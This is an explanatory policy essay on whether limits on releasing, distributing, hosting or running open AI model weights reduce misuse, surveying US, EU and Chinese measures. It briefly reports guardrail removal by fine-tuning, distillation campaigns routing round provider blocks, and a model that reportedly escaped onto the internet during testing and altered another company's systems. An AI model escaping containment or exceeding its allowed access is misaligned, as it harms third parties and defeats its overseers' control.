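# Whether Restricting the Distribution and Local Running of Open AI Model Weights Reduces Misuse

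## What open weights are and how a restriction could work

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download, copy, change and run. A developer makes a model open-weight by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Researchers, companies and public bodies like them because they can adapt them cheaply and keep sensitive data on their own machines. Criminals can use them too, and the developer cannot monitor that use or revoke their access. For that reason, governments have considered limits on publishing weights, on the websites that distribute them, on the companies that run the models for customers and on the devices that can run them.

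People disagree about whether such limits reduce misuse. Supporters argue that every obstacle keeps a dangerous tool from some of the people who would misuse it. Sceptics answer that anyone capable of serious harm will get the files anyway, so a ban mostly sends a political signal. Others would leave the weights unrestricted and rely instead on testing before release and on the companies that host models. Judging between these views requires knowing what the files are, what they cost to run, and where in their distribution a rule can be enforced.

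### Weights and what people do with them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and nudges the weights after each batch, so that the outputs improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts. What comes out at the end is a file. George Balston, writing in RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), calls that file "trivial to copy, and impossible to recall once distributed". (RUSI, the Royal United Services Institute, is a British defence and security think tank.)

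Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold the training data and code, so the model is not "open source" in the usual sense. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run the model and change it.

Running a trained model to get outputs, such as chatbot replies, is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning changes them by continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples, such as medical notes or text in a language the developer neglected. It can also remove guardrails, the training or filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Balston cites a test in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, removed the safety training from a small Llama 3 model in about five minutes, on a single graphics processor (GPU), for less than a dollar. The result is a derivative model, which can itself be published. The cost rises steeply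 with model size. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise.

Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and four bits only sixteen, so going from sixteen bits to four rounds each weight to a much coarser scale. The file shrinks to a quarter of its size and the answers get worse, though often only slightly. Developers can reduce this loss by training the model with the rounding in place, as Moonshot did in the later stages of training Kimi K3. Quantisation matters here because it lowers the price of the machine a user needs.

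### Closed models, hosts and self-hosting

Every request to a closed model passes through a service the developer controls, so the developer can filter prompts, keep logs, suspend accounts and fix faults for everyone at once. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026 at the US government's direction.

An open-weight model reaches most people through a host, a company that runs the model on its own or rented servers and sells access. A host has nearly all the controls that the developer of a closed model has, but only over its own customers, who can switch to another host serving the same model. Balston reviewed the published documentation of five prominent hosts (Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI) and found that none described a mandatory safety filter on every prompt and output. The companies may do more than they document, but a user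 who wants an unfiltered service still has several hosts to try.

Self-hosting users run the model on hardware they own or rent, so no other company sees the conversation or supervises it. If they rent the hardware, the cloud company still has a customer record and a payment. Running the model locally, on a machine the user owns, avoids these records too.

### What it takes to run a model

The main obstacle to self-hosting is memory. The memory a model's weights take up is the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights) times the bytes used for each one. A byte is eight bits, so a parameter stored at 4 bits takes half a byte.

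| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

These figures cover the weights alone. A running model also needs working memory, mainly to store data about the conversation so far. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo LLM Sizing Guide* adds 20% as a rule of thumb, which is too little for small models. ApXML's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the output of an online hardware calculator, puts the 8-billion-parameter model's total at 7.23 GB for a conversation of moderate length, nearly double the size of its weights. That still fits on a 12 GB gaming card of a kind sold since 2021, so anyone with a decent home computer can self-host a model of this size.

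Kimi K3 is at the other end of the size range. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) confirms the 2.8 trillion parameters and the 4-bit weights. At 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, but the programmer Simon Willison recorded a download of 1.56 terabytes (1,560 GB) on the day of release (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A 4-bit format also has to store scaling factors for small blocks of weights, and developers commonly keep some parts of a model at higher precision. According to Moonshot AI's model card, K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token (a word or a piece of one). The next token may use different parameters, so in ordinary use all 2.8 trillion have to stay loaded in memory.

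A server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs has 2.3 terabytes of memory, according to NVIDIA, which is enough for K3 and its working memory. In September 2026, RUSI estimated that this hardware would cost roughly £220,000 to £260,000 to buy or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent, so buying it costs about as much as renting it for seven or eight months. Eight GPUs are close to the minimum. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficiency, and 64 would rent for around £250,000 a month at the same rate. A small group that wants the model only for its own use can manage with the slower eight-GPU server.

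Almost nobody needs to spend this much to use K3, because Moonshot sells access at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with a discount for repeated input. The cost of hardware therefore keeps casual users from running K3 unsupervised, but they can still pay to use it. Most people use the largest models, which are also the most capable (Moonshot ranked K3 behind only two closed models at its launch), through a host or cloud company. Once they have downloaded a small model, they can run it without either.

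### Where the four kinds of limit act

The developer of an open model usually uploads its weights to a repository, a website such as Hugging Face or ModelScope that stores models for download. Hosts download the files and sell access to the model, and other people run it on their own hardware. Some users then do harm with it. In its explainer on open foundation models, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists scams, disinformation, fake sexual images of real people and help with hacking.

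A **release limit** is a rule on whether or when a developer may publish weights. It is the only limit that works before copies exist. It binds only developers within the rule-maker's jurisdiction, and a model published elsewhere is just as easy to download. A release limit can delay publication instead of banning it. In a framework co-written with Z.AI, Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese developer staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. This is a company describing its own good conduct, but it shows how a delay can let defenders use the model, and fix the flaws they find with it, before attackers can run it in private.

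A **distribution limit** acts at the repository, by removing weights or narrowing who may download them, but people can still share copies elsewhere. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in its 2024 report on open-weight models, gave the example of Mistral AI, which published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which the model could be deleted. Rehosting also takes no special skill. For example, a second Hugging Face account carries a copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless judge removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) similarly argues that halting downloads can slow the spread of a model that nobody can recall. Both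 are expert judgements, and neither document measures how many people stop looking for a model once it is removed.

Larger models also take longer to share. A 4 GB model takes a little over five minutes to download over a 100-megabit home connection, while Kimi K3 takes about a day and a half. A takedown is therefore more likely to work against giant models than against small ones, which people can pass around on a memory stick.

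A **hosting limit** is a duty or ban on companies that run open-weight models for others. It might require them to check customers' identities, filter requests, keep logs or refuse to host certain models. Unlike release and distribution limits, which apply once, to the file, a hosting limit applies every time someone uses a hosted model, even after the weights are public. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control at that stage. A hosting limit does not affect self-hosting, and a host in another country may ignore it.

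A **device limit** is a feature of the hardware, firmware or operating system that stops a machine from running certain models. In principle, it is the only limit that can still restrict people who run models themselves once the files are in circulation, but nobody has yet shown one working on the largest models.

Other defences apply after the model has produced its output. Banks block suspicious payments, software companies patch flaws, and firms that make custom DNA screen orders. These defences protect people from misuse of any model, open or closed, without restricting the weights.

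### Casual actors, organised criminals and states

How much any of these limits achieves depends on whom it affects. A casual actor is a would-be misuser who gives up when access takes effort, skill or money. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate is usually a casual actor, as is someone who tries a scam because a tool made it easy. Some casual actors stop if the first search result disappears.

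Organised criminals are harder to deter. A fraud ring with salaried staff can treat £31,000 a month as a business expense, or pay a technician to prepare a smaller model that runs on cheap hardware. Many have not needed to, since most of the criminal use recorded so far involved closed models, as Balston points out. His examples include a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT until OpenAI disrupted the network in July 2026. Closed models feature so heavily partly because developers can observe use of their own services, while use on private servers goes unseen. Even so, the record shows that criminals without an open-weight model can often use a closed one instead, with some deception.

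States can also buy any hardware on the market, train their own models, or steal closed ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, although as of December 2025 they knew of no confirmed, public case of stolen weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that restricting weights makes misuse harder for the lower tiers of attacker but does very little against anyone who can train a model or steal one. Organised criminals and states are the determined actors, meaning those who will spend time, money or skill to get round an obstacle.

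Tse and colleagues sort users by technical means into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and they think what passes between these tiers matters more than any one tier alone. One capable team can remove a model's guardrails and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only has to download. A restriction that at first stops casual actors can therefore fail once a more determined actor has done this.

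### A test for harm avoided

A restriction reduces harm only when somebody who would have done harm loses access and then finds nothing else that serves. Adding this up over the types of actor gives the test that the following sections apply:

*Harm avoided = the sum, over types of actor, of baseline harm × share who lose access × share of those who find no substitute*

Baseline harm is the harm a type of actor would do with the model if there were no restriction. Substitution covers any switch to another model, source or tool. The numbers below are invented, only to show how the parts interact. Suppose 1,000 casual actors would each do 1 unit of harm, and 10 determined actors would each do 100.

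| | Baseline harm | Lose access | Of those, find no substitute | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual actors | 1,000 | 60% | 70% | 420 |
| Determined actors | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Total | 2,000 | | | 430 |

The restriction cuts harm by 430 units out of 2,000, a little over a fifth, but only 10 of those 430 units come from determined actors. With these numbers, supporters can be right that the restriction is useful even though sceptics are also right that it misses the dangerous people.

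Much of the dispute is about which numbers to use. If an equally good model is easy to get and 95% of the blocked casual actors switch to it, the casual row drops from 420 units to 30. If a determined actor republishes the files and only 10% of casual actors lose access, the row drops to 70. The bottom row grows if each determined actor can do 10,000 units of harm, as people fear with biological weapons. The same 1% reduction is then worth 1,000 units, more than everything gained from casual actors. A restriction that almost never stops determined actors may therefore still be worth having, provided the 1% reduction is real.

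Policy writers usually discuss substitution in terms of "marginal risk", the risk a release adds to what already exists. The NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, from other technology (including search engines and less capable AI models), and from open weights already in circulation. A blocked user might turn to any of these instead. Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness in this method. Several releases can each add little risk over the one before and still add up to a large increase, so a regulator who assesses one release at a time may never see a reason to object.

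The test is crude in other ways. It treats access as all or nothing, but a substitute may be slower or worse, which would prevent some of the harm. It leaves out delay, which is most of the benefit of a staged release. It also counts only misuse, not the harm to researchers, businesses and security teams who lose access to the model.

A restriction's outputs are what it directly produces, such as files removed, accounts closed or hosts fined, while its outcomes are changes in harm, such as fewer frauds, break-ins or victims. Download counts fall somewhere in between. In the invented example, the restriction locks out 601 of 1,010 people, or 60%, but harm falls by only 21.5%, so an agency could accurately report the 60% without showing how much harm fell. Establishing the outcome requires measuring harm and estimating what it would have been without the restriction. That is hard at present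 because, as Bengio and colleagues concede, systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are remain limited for most risks.

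## What governments have restricted and what they have only proposed

As of early December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China have no general ban on publishing open weights. Most American rules in force govern what public bodies may buy and install. The EU places duties on developers, and China regulates companies that offer AI services to its public. Stricter measures appear only in bills, recommendations or press reports. Very few of the adopted or proposed measures would affect a private person who already has the weights.

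### American rules on releasing weights

The US government considered restricting the release of model weights in 2024 and decided against it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required the NTIA to study models with widely available weights. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of the resulting report, compares three options: restricting the weights of some classes of model, monitoring the models and preparing to respond, or accepting and even promoting openness. Restriction could have meant a ban on publication, export controls, licences for firms that obtain weights, or a compulsory staged release.

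The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently, so it recommended monitoring. It advised the government to collect evidence, decide what level of risk would call for action, and act if a model reached that level. The advice was not binding, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had prompted it.

Two objections to restrictions that the NTIA recorded still apply. If other countries with capable developers don't restrict their weights, the risk will persist even if the United States does. A rule for large models would also miss some common abuse, because people were making sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with models well below the 10-billion-parameter threshold the agency used. In favor of restrictions, the agency noted that restricting models trained on biological data could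 make biological weapons harder to design or acquire.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export control on model weights. The control, listed under Export Control Classification Number 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to many countries. The department exempted published weights, in line with a long-standing principle that export law does not restrict published information. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, so the control would have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

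A closed model can be withdrawn much faster. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The directive worked because customers could use the models only as a service, and it could not have recalled published weights.

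The same article describes an executive order, also from June 2026, that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but the article argues that the government has since imposed one in practice. Early access matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because officials who find a serious fault after release cannot recall the weights.

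### Bans on government use

The main American measure in force against an open-weight developer is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order that federal civilian agencies stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), a news site's account of the official notice, dates the order to July 24, though the government did not publish it until October 20. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. It does not cover national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already addressed DeepSeek's use in those run by the intelligence agencies.

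An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product can ask for an exception within 60 days after the order is issued. It has to give a compelling reason, such as harm to an essential function, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides whether to grant the exception. If counted from July 24, the 60 days ended on September 22, four weeks before the public notice. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't make clear how to count the 60 days.

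Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The regulation behind such orders, on the government's document site govinfo, does not cover non-federal systems unless an order applies to a federal contractor or subcontractor.

American states acted earlier. In February 2025, Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) listed executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia, and bills in Georgia and Kansas that would also cover other Chinese models. One governor's order barred state employees from using DeepSeek on government devices, contractors from using it on state equipment, and everyone from downloading or using it over state wireless networks. The network ban technically applies to visitors in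 public buildings, but they can avoid it by switching to a phone connection. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers, also in February.

These bans protect the government as a user. DHS's stated concerns were that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the state wide access to company systems, and that prompts typed by officials could end up there. Those concerns apply to DeepSeek's app and hosted service, but not to weights running on an American agency's own server, which can run without sending anything to DeepSeek. DHS was also concerned that the models themselves might contain malware or other security flaws, which would affect the weights too. But none of these concerns is about a fraudster or hacker using DeepSeek against somebody else, so even perfect compliance by every agency wouldn't show whether restrictions reduce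 misuse.

### Proposals after Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 widened the American debate from one Chinese company to Chinese open-weight models in general. Press reports described plans to put Chinese developers on the Entity List and to bar the government from buying their models.

The Commerce Department's Entity List identifies foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. Anyone sending them American goods, software or technology covered by export rules needs a licence, which the department usually refuses. A listing can make it harder for a developer to buy chips, which may slow its next model, but it doesn't prohibit the developer from publishing weights or Americans from downloading them.

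Zhipu, which also trades as Z.AI, shows the limits of this tool. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025, but it has kept publishing models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. The developer put it at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The listing did not keep a capable model off the internet, though it may have slowed Zhipu down. One company's record isn't enough to tell how much faster Zhipu would have moved without the listing.

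American agencies have also tried to protect closed models from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on a huge scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say the companies took billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, by buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among developers and using grey-market proxies to get round geographic blocks. When a provider cut off one route, automated systems switched to another.

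The advisory recommends countermeasures but is not binding. If American companies blocked distillation, Chinese developers would need more time and money to reach the same level. That would lengthen the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. This would help without restricting any weights, but how much depends on how far Chinese progress relies on distillation. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but that is an accusation from one side of a trade dispute, and they don't say how good the models would have been without it.

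The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the fullest set of American proposals on November 20, 2026, in their joint report *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The committees had begun their investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). They later added the delivery company DoorDash.

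Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises their findings, which are mostly about dependence. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year. They are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the best, while the top American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. The committees also concluded that Chinese progress relies on distillation, that Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent, and that the risks are growing. Their most concrete evidence on misuse again concerns Zhipu's model. Removing most of its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

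The chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese manufacturers whose network equipment Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The three companies' own evidence supports the comparison only in part. DoorDash, which had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, told the committees that replacing one of them could take up to six months but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Radio equipment on thousands of towers could not be replaced that quickly. The committees' claim that models are harder to trace is better supported. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the base model.

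The committees' report makes twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The committees would also keep Chinese models out of the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure and, apart from narrow waivers, out of federal systems and contractors' work for the government. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies and utilities to ignore security to cut costs. If he is right, advice to the private sector will achieve little unless the law requires companies to follow it.

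A duty on infrastructure operators would extend the present rules, which cover only government systems and contractors. Ordinary companies and criminals could still download the same weights. Sanctions that block payments would also miss many corporate users. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had not paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one.

Two bills point in the same direction. The No Adversarial AI Act would ban all models from foreign adversaries from federal systems, and had not passed when its sponsor, John Moolenaar, promoted it in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Two senior House Republicans have also urged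 President Trump to back low-cost American models, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports. (Separate proposals on chip security concern the hardware.)

Promoting American open weights makes sense as a way to reduce dependence on China. It does nothing to reduce misuse and may increase it, since criminals can remove the guardrails from an American model just as easily as from a Chinese one. The US government is treating the developer's nationality as the main problem, so its policy could achieve its goal without reducing the number of capable models in circulation.

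### Whether weights are protected speech

If Congress tried to stop Americans from publishing weights, developers would probably challenge the law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. In older film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required that censors decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a judge promptly review their decisions.

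The argument that the First Amendment protects model weights comes from cases about software. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Several organisations urged the NTIA to apply similar reasoning to weights. The Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, compared weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and argued that both "communicate information to a computer".

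The free-speech argument is weaker for model weights than for source code. A programmer can read source code and learn how it works, but nobody can read an idea from a list of 2.8 trillion numbers that a training process set automatically. If weights convey information only to a computer, they seem more like a machine part than a pamphlet. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights.

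Courts could also take a middle position. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Courts might uphold a narrow restriction on weights with a demonstrated dangerous capability for the same reason, but a broad ban on large open models would be harder to defend.

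Supporters of a law specifically targeting Chinese models could cite the TikTok case. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, relying mainly on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. That reasoning applies quite well to DeepSeek's app but poorly to downloaded model weights, which can run without any connection to their developer.

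Government purchasing rules avoid nearly all of these problems because an agency that declines to run a model doesn't stop anyone from publishing it. They are the easiest restrictions to defend in court but among the least relevant to misuse.

### What the EU requires of open-weight developers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. Offering the weights for download there counts as placing the model on the market. Since August 2025, most providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

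Open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, they lose the exemption even if the licence's restrictions apply only above a certain number of users. The exemption probably doesn't cover models under some new Chinese licences, which, the House Homeland Security Committee notes, require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

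The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risk. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would pass the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot trained K2, K3's smaller predecessor, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 very probably exceeds the threshold.

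The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Once the weights are published, protecting them from theft serves little purpose, and a developer that can't see how people use its model will learn of few incidents to report. The duties to test and to reduce risk matter most before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

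The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU if its model poses systemic risk.

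These powers are somewhat effective against a company with European customers, such as Alibaba with its cloud business. A small Chinese laboratory with no staff, assets or sales in Europe could ignore a fine, and the Commission would have trouble collecting it. The lab could also exclude Europe in its licence, in which case a company that builds the model into a product for the European market can become responsible in the developer's place under the Commission's guidelines. The Commission could then enforce the rules against that company, but only where there is a commercial product.

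Neither route reaches the person who misuses a model. The guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing guardrails takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act's duties on those who use AI systems also exempt purely personal, non-professional use. Criminal law and laws on tools for making sexual images still apply to what people do with a model. If the Commission recalls a model, it can at most remove it from the official download pages.

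### What Beijing has said and what it has considered

China's position matters more than its rivals' for the supply of new open-weight models, because Chinese companies publish so many of the best ones. The government has encouraged these releases. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping called for more open source, openness and sharing.

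Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, disagrees with observers who took Xi's line about openness as a promise of continued open-weight releases. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he points out that Xi's next theme was risk awareness, security and control, and that the phrase about openness dates back to a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed. China's main regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to emphasizing development and security equally. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

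Chinese law already limits hosting through detailed rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public, particularly on political content, and people who go online there pass through several layers of identity checks. Webster thinks this is one reason the government tolerates open releases. A dissident could in theory run an uncensored model in private, but would still have to reach an audience over platforms that the state monitors. The releases also win goodwill and cloud customers abroad, and they help start-ups attract money and talent while a chip shortage makes it hard to serve users directly.

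He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for Beijing to change course. In August, he could cite a joint US and UK government assessment that recent Chinese models were significantly behind in offensive cyber ability. The September report on Zhipu's model makes that assessment less reassuring. If the model is as capable as its American tester found, Chinese companies can now be attacked with the same freely available tool as everyone else.

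Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. No such rule had appeared by early December 2026. It could range from closing Chinese companies' paid services to foreign customers to stopping the publication of weights altogether, and only the second would be a release limit. The government certainly has the power to impose a release limit, as Webster notes. Such a limit would probably reduce the supply of new open-weight models more than any measure now before Congress, though Beijing would be acting for its own reasons and might still allow the release of weaker models.

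### The measures compared

In the table, "in force" means that a measure has legal effect now.

| Measure | Status | What it binds | Does it reach someone who already holds a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA recommendation, 2024 | Advice to monitor, not restrict | Nobody | No |
| US export category ECCN 4E091, January 2025 | Commerce announced its rescission in May 2025 | Exporters of the most advanced closed weights; published weights exempt | No |
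| US directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Ended; Anthropic restored the models on July 1 | One developer's two closed models | Customers never held a copy |
| DHS order on DeepSeek, July 2026 | In force | Federal civilian agencies; contractors only where an order applies to them | Only on the systems it covers |
| US state bans on DeepSeek, from 2025 | In force in several states | State devices, equipment and networks | Only on those devices and networks |
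| Entity List entry for Zhipu, January 2025 | In force | Anyone exporting controlled American items to Zhipu | No |
| Further Entity List placements and procurement bans | Reported plans, July 2026 | Exporters to the listed firms; government buyers | Only government buyers |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, September 2026 | Advice | Nobody | No |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Federal agencies | Only on federal systems |
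| House committees' recommended bars, November 2026 | Proposal | Federal systems, contractors, high-risk infrastructure functions | Only in those settings, with narrow waivers for federal work |
| EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models | In force; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Developers who place models on the EU market, and some companies that build on them | No, unless the holder becomes a provider |
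| China's rules on generative AI services | In force | Companies serving the public in China | Only if the holder runs such a service |
| Chinese limits on overseas access | Reportedly considered | Chinese developers | No |

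## The case that restricting release reduces misuse

People who want restrictions usually propose them only for models above some level of danger, and hardly any want to ban every open-weight model. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, argued in 2023 that catastrophic risk justifies restricting access to the most dangerous systems, as Lanzos notes in *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated*. That summer Bengio also told a US Senate subcommittee that governments should limit who has access to powerful AI.

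Other supporters differ on when a restriction should apply. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want stricter conditions for release as models get more capable. They think developers may one day give some weights only to verified users with an approved purpose. Mark MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but would outlaw any model, open or closed, that fails a government safety assessment. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source project Drupal, proposes a stricter test for restricting release in *Responsibility follows control*. He would block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

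The case for restriction combines four arguments: nobody can undo a release, small obstacles stop many people, a model that companies can't use loses support, and delay gives defenders time.

### Nobody can undo a release

Wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing it, because a developer can publish the weights later but can't take them back once published. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up control over users and safeguards. Some developers who favour open weights also accept this, including Thinking Machines, whose *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes release as irreversible and proposes staged releases and support for defenders.

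A developer has more ways to respond to a fault if it finds the fault before publishing a model's weights. According to MacCarthy, Meta made its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 available to the public on July 9, 2026. On August 5, it disclosed that the model had got onto the internet during security testing and altered another company's systems. Because Meta had not published the weights, it could still change or withdraw the model. If it had published them in July, it could only have warned people. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version.

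A simple calculation shows how long a developer should wait. Suppose a release is worth B per month to legitimate users, and there is a probability p that the model has a dangerous capability that would cause harm H. Waiting t months costs tB. If testers have a probability q of finding the danger in that time, waiting saves pqH on average. It is worth it when:

*pqH > tB*

In an invented example, a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, testing has a 50% chance of finding the danger, releasing a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm, and release brings 5 units of benefit a month. Waiting for the tests would prevent 25 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than five months. If nobody learns anything during the wait, no delay is worthwhile. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to delay a release while people study the model, but not to withhold it forever.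 The calculation assumes that the developer acts on what testers find and that nobody else publishes an equivalent model.

A company that discovers an intruder using its closed model can cut off access, which the developer of an open model cannot do. Closed models are still not perfectly controllable. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, notes that a group on Discord got unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos while it was still limited to a small private test. Users also keep finding ways round the safeguards on closed services. Lambert is right that supporters of restriction often exaggerate how secure these services are.

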